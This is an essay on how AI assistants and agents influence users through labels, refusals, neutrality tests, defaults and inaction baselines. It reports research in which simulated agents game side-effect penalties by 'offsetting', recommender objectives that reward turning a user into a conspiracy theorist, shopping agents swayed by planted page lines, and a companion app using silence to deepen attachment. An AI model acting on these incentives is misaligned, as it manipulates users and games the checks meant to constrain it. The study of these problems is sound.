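An AI system's wording can be left alone and the reader warned about its influence, but whether a warning works depends on its content. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, 1,601 Americans read AI-written messages about public policies, and the messages moved their views by 9.74 percentage points on average. Telling some of them that an AI had written the message made no significant difference, though nearly all of those told who wrote their message believed it. In Naaman's experiments, a disclaimer that the assistant could make mistakes did not protect people either.

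A warning about political bias seems to have more effect. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports an experiment with 2,144 Americans who disagreed with most economists about some policy. ChatGPT was instructed to persuade them of the economists' view while staying truthful, and it was less persuasive when participants had first read that it was biased. The warning can be seen as protecting them from influence, but it also left more of them with a belief that most economists reject, so the warning was itself wording that affected what they thought.

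### Refusing and changing the subject

An assistant that refuses to discuss the council's plan avoids choosing between "driving tax" and "clean-air charge", but it may still influence the resident. Fisher and colleagues argue that taking no position implicitly favours the stronger side. In international conflicts, for example, neutrality often benefits the stronger country.

Suppose that opponents of the charge have put up more posters than supporters, and that 60 of every 100 residents who consult the assistant oppose it. If the assistant gave the third answer, ten of those opponents would change their minds, leaving 50. If it refused to answer, all 60 would still oppose the charge. Refusing would not change what residents thought before they asked, but it would leave ten more opponents than the third answer would.

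This example fits the claim about the stronger side, but a small change reverses the result. If the third answer would have raised opposition from 60 to 65, refusing helps the supporters, who are the weaker side. So refusing affects opinion whenever the answer it replaces would have, but which side it helps depends on that answer. A developer can't know which side that is without testing both the answer and the refusal.

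Refusal can also influence people without persuading them. Fisher and colleagues give the example of people from a minority group who ask about their rights, get no reply, and may then fail to use a right they have. A user may also draw conclusions about a question from the refusal to answer it. If an assistant explains bus fares but declines to explain the new charge, she may infer that the charge is scandalous, or that the facts are in dispute when they aren't.

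A pattern of refusals can be partisan even if each refusal is bland. An assistant that writes a speech for one candidate but politely declines to write one for her rival has helped the first candidate. Nobody could detect this by reading a single reply. Refusing both would be even-handed, but it would still matter more to a candidate who can't afford a speechwriter.

Even when an assistant avoids a question, the wording of its reply can influence the user further. Fisher and colleagues imagine someone who asks what share of the budget should go to schools. An assistant could reply that schools serve pupils aged 5 to 18, which is true but unhelpful. It could also reply that the current share is 30%. This only states a fact, but the user may take it as an endorsement of 30%. She may also use that figure as her starting point, much as a starting price changed what people said they would pay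 for safer roads.

Their formal definition of avoidance requires the reply to be more than a certain distance in meaning from the reply the user wanted. That distance doesn't measure influence. A remark about the history of school scandals is far in meaning from an answer about the budget, but it might do more to turn someone against school spending than a direct argument would. Refusal and avoidance can still be the right policy for some questions, such as which candidate to vote for. But because they still influence people, a developer needs to justify them by their effects or by the assistant's proper role.

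### Answers that both sides approve of

In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) report that the White House mandated "ideologically neutral" AI for all government contractors in July 2025. They say that OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic have since tuned their models against various neutrality tests to avoid political bias. Anthropic has also given its models standing instructions to avoid subjective political questions, and Fisher and colleagues cite these instructions as a way of producing refusals.

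Jonathan Stray's team has several complaints about the companies' tests. The tests are proprietary, and the companies publish few details of their methods. The tests cover only a scale from liberal to conservative and don't include people's judgments of the answers. The companies also don't rigorously define words such as "bias" and "balance", so a government buyer can't tell what a good score means. For instance, a model could pass by treating requests from the left and the right alike, even if no one had checked how its answers affect readers.

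Stray and colleagues propose a definition that outsiders can test. Take a question *x* on which two groups disagree, and let *s*₁ and *s*₂ be the average approval that each group gives to an answer *y*, from 0 to 1. First discard any answer that could be replaced by one that pleases one group more and the other no less. The answers that remain form what economists call the Pareto frontier. The neutral answer is the one on the frontier with the smallest gap between the groups:

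*y*\* = the answer on the frontier that minimises |*s*₁ − *s*₂|

Suppose supporters of the council's plan give the first answer 0.75 and opponents give it 0.45, while the second answer gets the reverse. The third gets 0.68 from supporters and 0.66 from opponents, and a refusal gets 0.40 from both. The refusal has no gap, but both groups prefer the third answer, so the refusal is not on the frontier. The third answer is the neutral one. Adding an outrageous answer that one side hated would not change this result, whereas a company could shift the least influential option by describing a page that preselects A. Adding an answer that both sides liked better could change which answer is neutral.

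To test the definition, Stray and colleagues picked 20 US policy issues that depend on values, such as abortion, gun control and immigration. For each issue, they took ten questions, ranging from neutral to heated, from Reddit posts. Five models answered in their default style: GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, Grok 4.1 and Llama Maverick. GPT 5.4 also wrote an answer for each side and a balanced answer, which had a short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence about trade-offs. In total, the models wrote 1,600 answers. Each of 7,434 participants gave a position on four issues, read one answer on each and rated it without knowing which model had written it.

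The table gives average approval from the more conservative and more liberal sides, where 0.5 is the middle of the scale. The last column shows how often each kind of answer was the neutral one by the paper's definition.

| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | Neutral answer on |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 60% of issues |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 15% |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 15% |
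| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 10% |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0% |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0% |
| GPT, conservative | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0% |
| GPT, liberal | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0% |

The two sides rated the balanced answers almost equally, and each rated them only 0.06 lower than an answer written for its own side. Every issue had at least one answer that scored above 0.60 with both sides. That is an achievement on subjects like these, though 0.60 is only a little above the middle of the scale.

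The default answers of four of the five models were more popular with liberals than with conservatives. A general liking for AI text among liberals does not seem to explain this, because they barely preferred the balanced answers. Grok's average gap was as small as that of the balanced answers, but both sides liked its answers less. Its average over 20 issues also hides differences between them, since liberals preferred its answers on abortion and conservatives preferred them on deportation. A user who asks about one issue may therefore still get an answer that one side likes more.

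On some issues, people approved less of a balanced answer than of one that took their side. Conservatives' approval was 26% lower on abortion, and liberals' was 14% lower on moving police funding to social services. Stray and colleagues attribute these differences to people who disapproved of including the other side. One participant rejected a balanced answer about school vouchers because "There are not two sides of this coin". People who think this way don't accept equal space as neutral, and on a question of fact they would sometimes be right. The study avoided that difficulty by choosing issues of value.

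The definition measures even-handedness as judged by people on each side, and does so better than a test in which a company grades its own model, but it doesn't measure influence. Participants stated their position on each issue only once, before reading the answers. The researchers could therefore sort them into sides but couldn't see whether anyone changed sides afterwards, as some may well have. One participant praised Gemini's answer about the minimum wage by saying, "I didn't think of it that way before".

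Two answers could get the same approval and have quite different effects. Suppose 60 of 100 residents support the council's charge. One answer gives the cost as £8 a day, and nobody changes sides. Another gives it as £1,760 a year, which most supporters had never worked out, and ten of them turn against the plan, so it loses its majority. Both sides might still rate the two answers equally highly, because both answers are accurate and give each side a paragraph.

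People's sense that a text is balanced is also a poor guide to whether it has changed their views. In Naaman's experiments with the biased writing assistant, about three-quarters of its users called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced". To measure the effect of balanced answers, researchers could ask participants for their position again after reading. They would also need to compare several balanced answers to the same question, because a single answer would have to be compared with no answer, and people who get no answer still see the posters.

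## What an assistant does when the user has not said

People who ask an assistant to do something usually leave out most of the details, so the assistant has to decide what to do about them. Its default behaviour is what it does when nobody has specified a detail.

Some defaults are product settings, which work much like the default on a pension form. ChatGPT saves conversations unless the user deletes them or opens a temporary chat, as Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria note in *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* (2026), a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US non-profit. They also criticise companies that train models on users' conversations by default, since some users probably don't know they can switch this off. They say Meta AI offers no way to opt out.

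Other defaults concern content that the user didn't ask for. Someone who wants a quick dinner idea may not say whether she eats meat, and someone planning a holiday may not say whether he would rather fly or take the train. The assistant will suggest something anyway, and the user has no box to untick. The assistant could add after a chicken recipe that a vegetarian version is available, but she will already have read the chicken recipe, and if it gives both recipes, it still has to put one first.

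Defaults matter more when an AI agent buys, books or installs something on the user's behalf. A user can easily ignore a recipe the agent suggests, but has to pay for a ticket it books. OpenAI's *release notes* (2026) explain how users of its personal agents, called dots, can save a payment card for the agent to use. The notes warn that approving a purchase doesn't confirm the order, so users should check for the merchant's confirmation.

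### Booking one train ticket

Suppose a traveller tells her assistant to book a train for Friday but doesn't say whether the ticket should be refundable. A standard ticket costs £40 and a refundable one £55. The assistant can pick one, ask her, or stop without buying anything.

If the assistant picks, the better ticket depends on how likely she is to cancel. The standard ticket costs £40 whether or not she travels. If her chance of cancelling is *p*, the refundable ticket costs her £55 × (1 − *p*) on average. The costs are equal when *p* is 15/55, or about 27%, so the refundable ticket is better if she is more likely than that to cancel.

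The assistant doesn't know *p*. Suppose 70 of every 100 such travellers have firm plans and a 5% chance of cancelling, while the other 30 are unsure and have a 50% chance. The table shows what each group would spend on average.

| What the assistant does | 70 travellers with firm plans | 30 unsure travellers | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys the standard ticket | £2,800 | £1,200 | £4,000 |
| Buys the refundable ticket | £3,658 | £825 | £4,483 |
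| Asks, and everyone picks the better ticket | £2,800 | £825 | £3,625 |

The standard ticket is the better default here. Asking saves a further £375, or £3.75 per traveller, so it is worthwhile if the average traveller would pay less than that to avoid the question, which is probably true of a single question. But the assistant could also ask about the departure time, the route, the class, the seat and any railcard, and most of those answers would be worth less. A traveller who had to answer them all would gain little from using the assistant.

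Stopping avoids buying the wrong ticket, but the fare may rise in the meantime. If the standard fare has risen to £70 by the time she reads the assistant's message on Thursday night, stopping has cost her £30. By comparison, buying the standard ticket for an unsure traveller costs her only £12.50 more on average than buying the refundable one. If the assistant asks a question and she doesn't see it in time, the result is the same as stopping, so an assistant that asks still needs a default for users who don't reply.

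Whether an assistant should ask first also depends on how easily the user can undo a mistake. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), an earlier version of the company's public description of how its models should behave, gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files. It recommends working out which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and asking questions where appropriate. An assistant that moved the files into a folder would have much less need to ask. If the railway let people change their ticket type for free until midnight, the assistant could likewise book first and ask afterwards.

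### What a question adds

A clarifying question is a form of required choice if the assistant won't continue without an answer, but the assistant still chooses the question's wording and subject. "Would you like to save £15 with a standard ticket?" and "Would you like to protect your trip for £15?" describe the same two tickets. Either question also draws attention to refunds, while the assistant may have chosen the 8:15 train without mentioning the 9:40. The traveller can correct a choice she hears about, but she may never learn that there was a later train.

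The design of the buttons also matters, because it can make one response more prominent than another. ChatGPT sometimes suggests a break after a long session, and the user has to respond. In the version that Joshi and colleagues reproduce, "keep chatting" is on a large black button, while the way out is a line of small text reading "This was helpful".

Asking questions can also reduce the user's privacy. When Joshi and colleagues asked about furniture for a particular style of home, ChatGPT and Claude both asked for the layout with room dimensions, the existing furniture and the budget. The researchers count this as a dark pattern, a design that may manipulate users against their interests, though they accept that such questions can help. It is a weak example of manipulation, because an assistant needs to know the size of a room to recommend a sofa that fits. But a user who answers still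 tells a company more about her home than she had planned to.

### Agents as choosers

An agent that fills in details for a user often gets them from a web page that somebody else has arranged. Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, tested how much the arrangement affects what the agent buys. They gave agents two product pages from a simulated online shop, open in separate tabs, and told them to put the better product in the cart. In some trials, one page had an extra line, such as "This product is a best seller!" The study covered 17 models and more than 80,000 trials. Thirty people also made 50 choices each between the same products.

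The original pairs had similar prices and ratings, and in another version the researchers made them identical. The table shows by how many percentage points the agent's chance of picking a product changes if it sees that product first or if the page has the extra line.

| Chooser | Seen first, original pairs | Seen first, identical price and rating | Extra line, original pairs | Extra line, identical price and rating |
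|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Nano | +88.8 | +92.7 | +0.5 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −13.6 | −50.5 | +30.5 | +35.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −9.2 | −23.5 | +37.2 | +55.9 |
| GPT-5 | +16.7 | −5.1 | +13.4 | +53.3 |
| People | +4.0 | – | +9.9 | – |

Gemini's figure of −50.5 means that, when choosing between two products, it picked a product about 25% of the time when that product came first and 75% when it came second. Swapping the tabs would therefore change about half of its purchases. GPT-4.1 Nano picked the first product it saw about 96% of the time. Order usually mattered more when prices and ratings were identical, presumably because the agents had fewer other reasons to prefer one product. A user loses little if order decides between two equally good kettles, but the order could matter a great deal to the companies that sell them.

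Cherep and colleagues conclude that agents are more susceptible than people on every dimension they measured, but their evidence is weaker than that suggests. The people saw only the original pairs, and on those pairs just four of the 17 models showed a statistically significant order effect. The extra line had a larger effect on people than on nine of the models. The clearest difference was that agents followed customer ratings more strongly, which raised the chance of a purchase by 81 percentage points for one model and 5 for people. Preferring a well-rated product isn't obviously a mistake, although the researchers cite evidence that ratings are often a poor guide to quality. Companies have also released several generations of models since the study. Montero-Porras and colleagues cite a June 2026 paper by Cherep, Pattie Maes and Nikhil Singh, which found that agents' responses to defaults,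 suggestions and highlighting can be substantially larger than people's.

An agent behaves very differently when it is told what the user wants. Cherep and colleagues gave six models a sentence about the user, such as that she didn't trust expert recommendations. This almost eliminated the effect of the extra lines that mentioned experts or other endorsements. But the models treated a stated preference more like a switch than a matter of degree. If the sentence described a tight budget, they chose mainly on price and gave ratings much less weight. So an agent that asks first can protect the user from the way the shop presents its products, but it may give a casual answer too much weight. If she says she would like to keep the cost down, it may choose the cheapest kettle in the shop even if the reviews are very bad.

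### A default in the agent's instructions

In October 2026, Montero-Porras and colleagues tested how agents respond to a pre-filled number. Seven models each played two four-player games in which every player made a single decision. In one game, the model chose how many tokens, from 0 to 30, to take from a shared resource that shrinks in value if the group takes too much. In the other, it chose how many tokens to contribute to a common fund that pays out only if the group gives at least 60 tokens.

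The researchers recorded the probability the model gave to each number, with and without a sentence presenting one number as the default. They worded that sentence in four ways. If a model chose 18 with a probability of 20% when there was no default and 80% when 18 was already filled in, the default had a pull of 60 percentage points. The table gives the average pull.

| Description of the pre-filled number | Taking tokens | Contributing tokens |
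|---|---|---|
| Pre-selected, but you can change it | 53 | 41 |
| Pre-filled, and you may keep it or choose another | 70 | 43 |
| Shown by default, and you can select whatever you prefer | 42 | 15 |
| Suggested by the system, and you choose | 70 | 32 |

Stressing the model's freedom to choose weakened the default's effect in both games. Small changes in wording could greatly change an individual model's choices. Llama 3.3 took 18 tokens with 99% probability when the prompt described that number as pre-selected, but almost never when it was invited to select whatever it preferred. GPT-5.4 took 26 tokens, a number no sensible strategy would lead to, with 27% probability under the first wording in the table and 88% under the second.

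Montero-Porras and colleagues conclude that wording matters more than which model makes the choice. This is doubtful for the contribution game, where GPT-5.4 and Gemma 4 barely responded to the default under any wording, while Llama 3.3 followed it almost completely under the first wording. They also conclude, with better support, that a single prompt can't establish how susceptible a model is. The experiment used games rather than purchases and didn't include Claude or Gemini. The GPT models also had to answer without reasoning first, so a shopping agent that reasons before it buys might behave differently.

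Experiments like this can include a comparison that is hard to make with people, because the same model can play the same game again without the default sentence and with no memory of the previous run. But the rest of the prompt still matters. The defaults had less effect when the researchers allowed only 0, 15 or 30 tokens.

In all these experiments, the arrangement acts on the agent instead of the user. If an agent buys a kettle because of a "best seller" label, its user may see only a message with the model and price. Barton and Grüne-Yanoff point out that people can avoid a nudge only if they know about it, and she never saw the label. Asking for her approval before paying would let her catch a wrong price, but she would be judging one kettle without seeing the alternative. A developer could instead have the agent compare the pages in both orders and consult her only if its choice changed.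 That would take more computing but save her attention for cases where the order mattered.

### Defaults that developers publish

Some developers publish how their models should behave when nobody has given instructions. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) defines a default as the assistant's "best guess" when the user or developer hasn't specified a preference. Thaler suggested the same phrase as a name for his own policy. The earlier version of the Spec explains why defaults are necessary. Someone who asks for code might want an explanation or just something that runs, and a model that worked this out each time would be slower and less predictable.

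OpenAI sorts defaults by how people can change them. Context alone can change defaults about tone and style, so a user who asks for a realistic pirate has implicitly allowed swearing. Defaults about truthfulness and objectivity change only if someone explicitly asks. Neither users nor developers can override OpenAI's fixed rules, most of which concern serious harm.

The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from October 29, 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models increasingly need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that OpenAI removed most of the detailed style rules, leaving more to users' preferences, and added a section on how models should use memories and earlier conversations. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI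 Updates Its Model Spec*, points out that controlling side effects used to be a fixed rule and is now a default that users can override. Mowshowitz regrets the change, though an AI model consulted for the post predicted that it would make no practical difference.

The new text also warns models against privately deciding what someone "really" wants. If a user asks the model to send an angry email that she may regret, it can raise the point, but it shouldn't act as if she has already made the decision it predicts. This is in tension with the idea of a default as a best guess, because an assistant that buys the standard ticket without asking has also acted on a prediction of what the user would decide. The two ideas are compatible if the assistant guesses only about things the user left open and never uses a guess to override what she said, though it still has to judge which things she left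 open.

Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which emphasises character and virtue. Rules make it easier for a user to find out in advance what an assistant will do, while good character may be more useful in cases nobody foresaw. No document could list every detail users leave out, so both companies have to rely on their models' judgment for many of them.

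Publishing a default doesn't guarantee that models follow it. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers against more than 100 statements about how they should behave and found inconsistencies of up to 20%. OpenAI reports broad improvement in its models since then, but says they still don't fully match its Model Spec. The Spec covers the model, not the whole product, so it doesn't determine whether ChatGPT saves a conversation.

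### Whether the power to change a default is enough

A developer might reply to the inevitability argument that its defaults bind nobody, since anyone who dislikes them can say so. This is a good answer to the charge of coercion but a weaker one to the charge of influence, because defaults can have large effects even on people who are free to opt out.

In the train ticket example, suppose the assistant buys standard tickets unless told otherwise. Ten of the 30 unsure travellers remember to ask for a refundable ticket, while the other 20 could ask but don't think to. The ten save £12.50 each on average, or £125 in total. If the assistant had asked everyone, the total saving would have been £375, so letting travellers change the default saves a third as much as asking them.

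Changing a default can also have unwelcome consequences. Joshi and colleagues mention a researcher who turned off ChatGPT's "data consent" option and lost two years of work when the system deleted the history. Letting context change the default spares users the effort, but the default then changes without their asking, and perhaps without their noticing. If the traveller bought refundable tickets for three work trips, an assistant with a memory may buy another for her holiday.

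The user may not be the person who changes the default, either. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that developers direct their applications within OpenAI's boundaries, and users direct the model within the developers' constraints. A railway that builds a booking assistant on an OpenAI model could therefore make refundable tickets the default, and its customers might never see the instruction. The 2025 version of the Spec justifies this latitude partly on the expectation that businesses with overly restrictive rules will lose out to competitors. Competition may work against a rule that stops customers from doing what they want, but it works less well against a default, because customers who never notice it have no reason to leave.

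Publishing a default gives outsiders a baseline. If OpenAI published a default of buying the cheapest ticket that meets the request, an auditor could count how many more refundable tickets the railway's version of the assistant sold. As with any baseline set by convention, the count would leave out the influence of OpenAI's own default.

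## Doing nothing as the baseline

An assistant that doesn't buy a train ticket may cost its user money, but it seems at least to have left her where she was. Formal models of AI influence often use such inaction as the baseline. A researcher runs a model once with the system acting and once with it doing nothing, and attributes any difference to the system. This is easy to do in a simulation, and it fits the common view that people are responsible for what they change, not for what would have happened anyway. The method comes from research on side effects, whose early examples involved robots breaking vases.

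### Vases and sushi

Suppose an engineer rewards a robot for carrying a box across a room. If the reward takes no account of a vase in the way, the robot has no reason to go round it. Nobody can list everything a robot ought not to break, so Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, looked for a general penalty. At each step the robot receives

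task reward − *β* × *d*

where *d* is the distance between the world as it now is and a baseline, and *β* sets how much that distance matters. Walking through the vase saves only a little time, so the penalty outweighs the gain. A robot that has to make an omelette will still break eggs, because the reward for the omelette is larger than the penalty.

The simplest baseline is the starting state. Krakovna and colleagues tried it with a simulated robot in a restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. Eating the sushi permanently changes the world from its starting state. With two of the three distance measures they tested, the robot took the dish off the belt to stop the customer from eating it. A penalty on any change in a user's opinions would have a similar flaw, since it would give a system a reason to stop users from changing their own minds.

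Using inaction as the baseline solves this problem, because the customer would also have eaten the sushi if the robot had done nothing. But it creates another problem, which appears in a second test. The robot earns 50 points for taking a vase off a belt before it breaks. The vase would have broken if the robot had done nothing, so every later step with an intact vase counts as a departure from the baseline. Under several versions of the penalty, the robot rescued the vase, collected its points and put the vase back on the belt. Krakovna and colleagues call this "offsetting". By the same logic, a health assistant that had earned its reward for persuading a smoker to quit would have a reason to get her to smoke again.

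Their solution was to compare the robot's action with doing nothing at the latest step only. The robot is then penalized once for moving the vase and gains nothing by undoing the rescue. But this version can miss delayed effects. If the robot puts a vase on the belt and it breaks two steps later, the baseline for those later steps already has the vase on the belt, so the robot isn't penalized for the break. The researchers therefore take the situation after the robot acts and the situation after it does nothing, run both forward with the robot inactive, and compare the two futures.

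Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) applied similar reasoning to people in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what we want it to be like and easy to do harm by deliberately manipulating it. A person's political beliefs might be an example. In their toy problem, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts, but someone is standing on the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and earns 10 points. Their agent calculates its reward as if the person would stay on the path whatever it did, so it goes the long way round for 1 point. If the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short path.

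For a recommender, the equivalent is to calculate the reward as if users' preferences developed the way they would under some default action. The mathematics works with any default, but Farquhar and colleagues say that some give more useful comparisons than others. A designer could simulate a policy she trusts, use a rule for how preferences tend to develop, or assume they stay at their current values. Each option removes the system's incentive to change people's preferences, but the system may still change them as a side effect. In Farquhar and colleagues' simulation, preferences drifted even when the recommendations were random.

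### Three ways to do nothing

"Doing nothing" can mean that nobody ever turned the system on, a version that Krakovna and colleagues attribute to Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein. It can also mean that the system is running but never acts, which they call the inaction baseline. Or it can mean that the system acts normally until a certain step and does nothing at that step.

What counts as doing nothing matters much more for a chatbot than for a robot in a room, which has about the same effect switched off as standing still. Suppose a woman with a persistent cough wants to know whether to see a doctor. If nobody had released the chatbot, she might have asked a pharmacist. If the chatbot exists but never replies to anyone, she may waste an evening on it first. If it has answered her questions for months and is silent only about the cough, she may decide to wait until it works again.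 The table gives invented figures for 100 people like her.

| Situation | People who see a doctor |
|---|---|
| Nobody released the chatbot | 50 |
| The chatbot never replies to anything | 45 |
| The chatbot is silent only on this question | 30 |
| The chatbot answers | 40 |

The chatbot's answer keeps ten people away from the doctor compared with a world without the chatbot, but sends ten people there compared with silence on this one question. Both baselines count as "inaction", so a researcher who reports only that word hasn't told readers whether the effect was good or bad.

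Comparing one step at a time can also hide a gradual change. Suppose each of 30 replies moves a user's opinion of a politician 2 points in the same direction on a 100-point scale, and silence would have left it unchanged. Together, the replies move her opinion 60 points from where silence throughout would have left it, but a rule that allowed 3 points per reply would never catch this. A company can shift its users a long way in the same manner if it tests each new version only against the last.

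### When preferences can change

Most methods for training AI systems to do what people want assume that people's preferences stay the same. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) drop that assumption in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They imagine Alice, who wants to be healthier and tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she asks it to ignore that instruction and help her order fast food. The assistant has to follow either her earlier request or her later one, and it may have helped to change what she wants.

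In the model, the world is in some state *s* at each step and the person is in some "cognitive state" *θ*, which includes her preferences, beliefs, mood and anything else that affects her judgment. The system takes an action *a*, and a transition rule gives the probability of each possible next state of the world and of the person, so an action can change both. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, *R<sub>θ</sub>*, which gives the score a person in that state would assign to any action. The earlier and later Alice can therefore score the same action differently.

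A policy, written *π*, is a rule for choosing actions. The inaction policy, *π*<sub>noop</sub>, always chooses to do nothing. Under this policy the person still passes through some sequence of cognitive states, and the probabilities of the possible sequences make up what the paper calls her "natural reward evolution". A policy influences her if it changes those probabilities:

P(*θ*<sub>0</sub>, *θ*<sub>1</sub>, …, *θ*<sub>*H*−1</sub> | *π*) ≠ P(*θ*<sub>0</sub>, *θ*<sub>1</sub>, …, *θ*<sub>*H*−1</sub> | *π*<sub>noop</sub>)

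Here *H* is the horizon, the number of steps over which the system plans. Any difference counts, whether large or small, good or bad, intended or accidental. A good mathematics tutor influences her pupils in this sense, so influence is not the same as manipulation. We can use the definition to determine whether a policy influences someone, but not how much.

Carroll and colleagues then define an incentive for influence. A goal creates one if every policy that best achieves the goal influences the person.

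### Bob and the conspiracy theories

The paper's main example is Bob, who starts out with no interest in conspiracy theories. At each step, the system can show him conspiracy content, which makes him a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which returns him to his natural state. The table shows how Bob scores the two actions in each state.

| | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy content |
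|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | +10 | −100 |
| Conspiracy-theorist Bob | −100 | +100 |

Suppose the system tries to maximise the total of the scores that Bob gives at the time, which is roughly what a recommender does when it learns to maximise engagement over a long period. If it does nothing for *H* steps, it gets 10*H*. If it shows him conspiracy content every time, it loses 100 at the first step and gains 100 at each of the others:

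−100 + 100(*H* − 1) = 100*H* − 200

Over two steps, doing nothing scores 20 and influencing Bob scores 0. Over three steps, doing nothing scores 30 and influencing him scores 100, and over ten the scores are 100 and 800. A system that plans at least three steps ahead will therefore do best by turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist, although the Bob it starts with would hate this. More generally, Carroll and colleagues consider a person who has two possible cognitive states and can't return to the first after leaving it. They prove that if the best average score per step is higher after influence than without it, influencing the person gives a higher total score over a long enough horizon.

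Planning only one step ahead would protect Bob under this goal, but it doesn't always help. Clickbait scores well immediately and loses readers' trust in the site later, so a system that plans only one step ahead is more likely to choose it. If the goal counts only the final Bob's verdict, the system has an incentive to influence him even over a single step, because the new Bob gives it +100.

The total also treats one Bob's −100 and the other's +100 as amounts on the same scale, which is debatable. The numbers alone don't justify siding with natural Bob, because the paper gives the same numbers to Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her couch. An AI trainer can nudge her to work out, which tired Diana dislikes and energised Diana wants. Many people would side with natural Bob against the conspiracy theorist but with energised Diana against the tired one, and no rule that uses only the numbers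 can give both verdicts.

Judging a system by the preferences a person would have had if it did nothing doesn't reliably protect that person either. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man called Derek longs to be a poet but would be unhappy as one. If the assistant does nothing, Derek will still want to be a poet. Under this standard, the assistant should therefore push him into poetry, even though he will later wish it hadn't.

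### A veto for every version of a person

Carroll and colleagues propose a stricter test, which they call "unambiguous desirability". A policy passes if every version of the person that the system could bring about thinks it at least as good as inaction:

EU<sub>*θ*</sub>(*π*) ≥ EU<sub>*θ*</sub>(*π*<sub>noop</sub>) for every *θ*

EU<sub>*θ*</sub>(*π*) is the total score that a person in state *θ* would expect to give everything the policy *π* does. Each Bob compares the two policies by his own standards, so nobody has to weigh one Bob's scores against the other's.

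Over ten steps, natural Bob gives inaction 100 points. He gives a policy that shows him conspiracy content just once 9 × 10 − 100 = −10, so he vetoes it. Every policy except inaction fails for the same reason. Conspiracy-theorist Bob would give inaction −1,000, but he can't veto it, because he can veto only policies he scores lower than inaction.

The test allows some influence. Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher and will stay stuck if the assistant does nothing. The undecided Taylor, the future cook and the future teacher all think either career would be better than staying stuck, so the assistant may encourage either one. To stop a system from doing nothing here, Carroll and colleagues add a rule that it must choose a policy that can't be improved for one version of the person without making it worse for another. The test doesn't settle which career the assistant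 should encourage.

Carroll and colleagues report that the philosopher L. A. Paul and Sunstein consider a nudge legitimate if people judge afterwards that it left them better off. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew objected that a nudge could pass this test by changing what people want, and proposed that people should approve of it both before and after. Carroll and colleagues describe their own test as a generalisation of Pettigrew's. It avoids one form of the circularity objection, because a system can't pass just by changing people so that they approve of it.

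This test has the drawback of making a system cautious. Diana stays on the couch because her tired self vetoes every nudge. The test also becomes harder to pass as a system becomes more capable of changing people, because each new version of a person could veto what it does. If the assistant could also turn Taylor into someone who thought indecision was best, it could no longer encourage either career. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that inaction may often be the only policy that passes, and suggest this might be a reason to ask whether anyone should build the system.

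### Whether inaction is neutral

Carroll and colleagues concede that it is hard to say what the inaction policy would be in practice, but they still think it is useful for theory. They advise extra caution about influence where the policy is especially hard to specify. One of their own examples illustrates the difficulty: a recommender must show either news or clickbait, and cannot show nothing. They count showing news as doing nothing because a site that ranks posts by users' votes would probably show it by default, but they admit that this is "somewhat arbitrary".

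The choice of baseline matters because the test favours whichever policy is chosen. Suppose Bob's favourite site already shows him conspiracy content at every step, and a researcher counts continuing to show it as doing nothing. Over ten steps, conspiracy-theorist Bob gives this baseline 1,000 points. If the site left out the content just once, he would give it 9 × 100 − 100 = 800, so he vetoes the change. Constant conspiracy content is now the only policy that passes, which reverses the earlier result even though neither version of Bob has changed his opinions.

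Even when a system has the option of doing nothing, inaction may have large effects. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent driving a car on a winding road. If it did nothing at any point, the car would crash, so a penalty that compares the agent's actions with doing nothing would not count any coffee it spilled in the car. Similarly, if an AI agent sells a user's old investments and then stops before buying new ones, its inaction leaves her with cash she never asked for.

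Silence in a conversation can also be deliberate. A companion app might stop replying for a day because lonely users come back more attached. If silence is the inaction policy, that day counts as having no influence, because it is being compared with itself. The indifference criterion that *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* applies to AI gives a more sensible result. It would count the silence as manipulation, because the app's designers chose it to be effective and not to reveal any reason to the user.

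The baseline could instead be that nobody had released the system, but then the user would probably have turned to other systems. Suppose two apps would each make Bob a conspiracy theorist, and he would use the second if the first did not exist. Measured against this baseline, the first app doesn't influence him, because he would have changed in the same way without it. The company behind the second app can use the same excuse. If the first app showed him ordinary news instead, it would count as influencing him, because it would have kept him from becoming a conspiracy theorist.

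Another problem is that algorithms may already have shaped people's preferences. In the model, natural Bob returns after one step of inaction, but real people may not recover so easily. In the experiment on X, people who left the algorithmic feed seem to have kept following accounts they had found through it. Doing nothing from now on shows how their present preferences would develop, but not what they would have wanted if no algorithm had ever ranked their posts.

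Some researchers avoid the comparison by looking at how a system changes someone. Akbulut and colleagues define manipulation as influencing a decision by deliberately circumventing or weakening the person's capacity to reason. In Bob's case, it would matter whether the system hid evidence from him or gave him honest arguments, and nobody would need to know what he would otherwise have believed. But measuring an effect still requires a baseline, and their experiment needed a control group.

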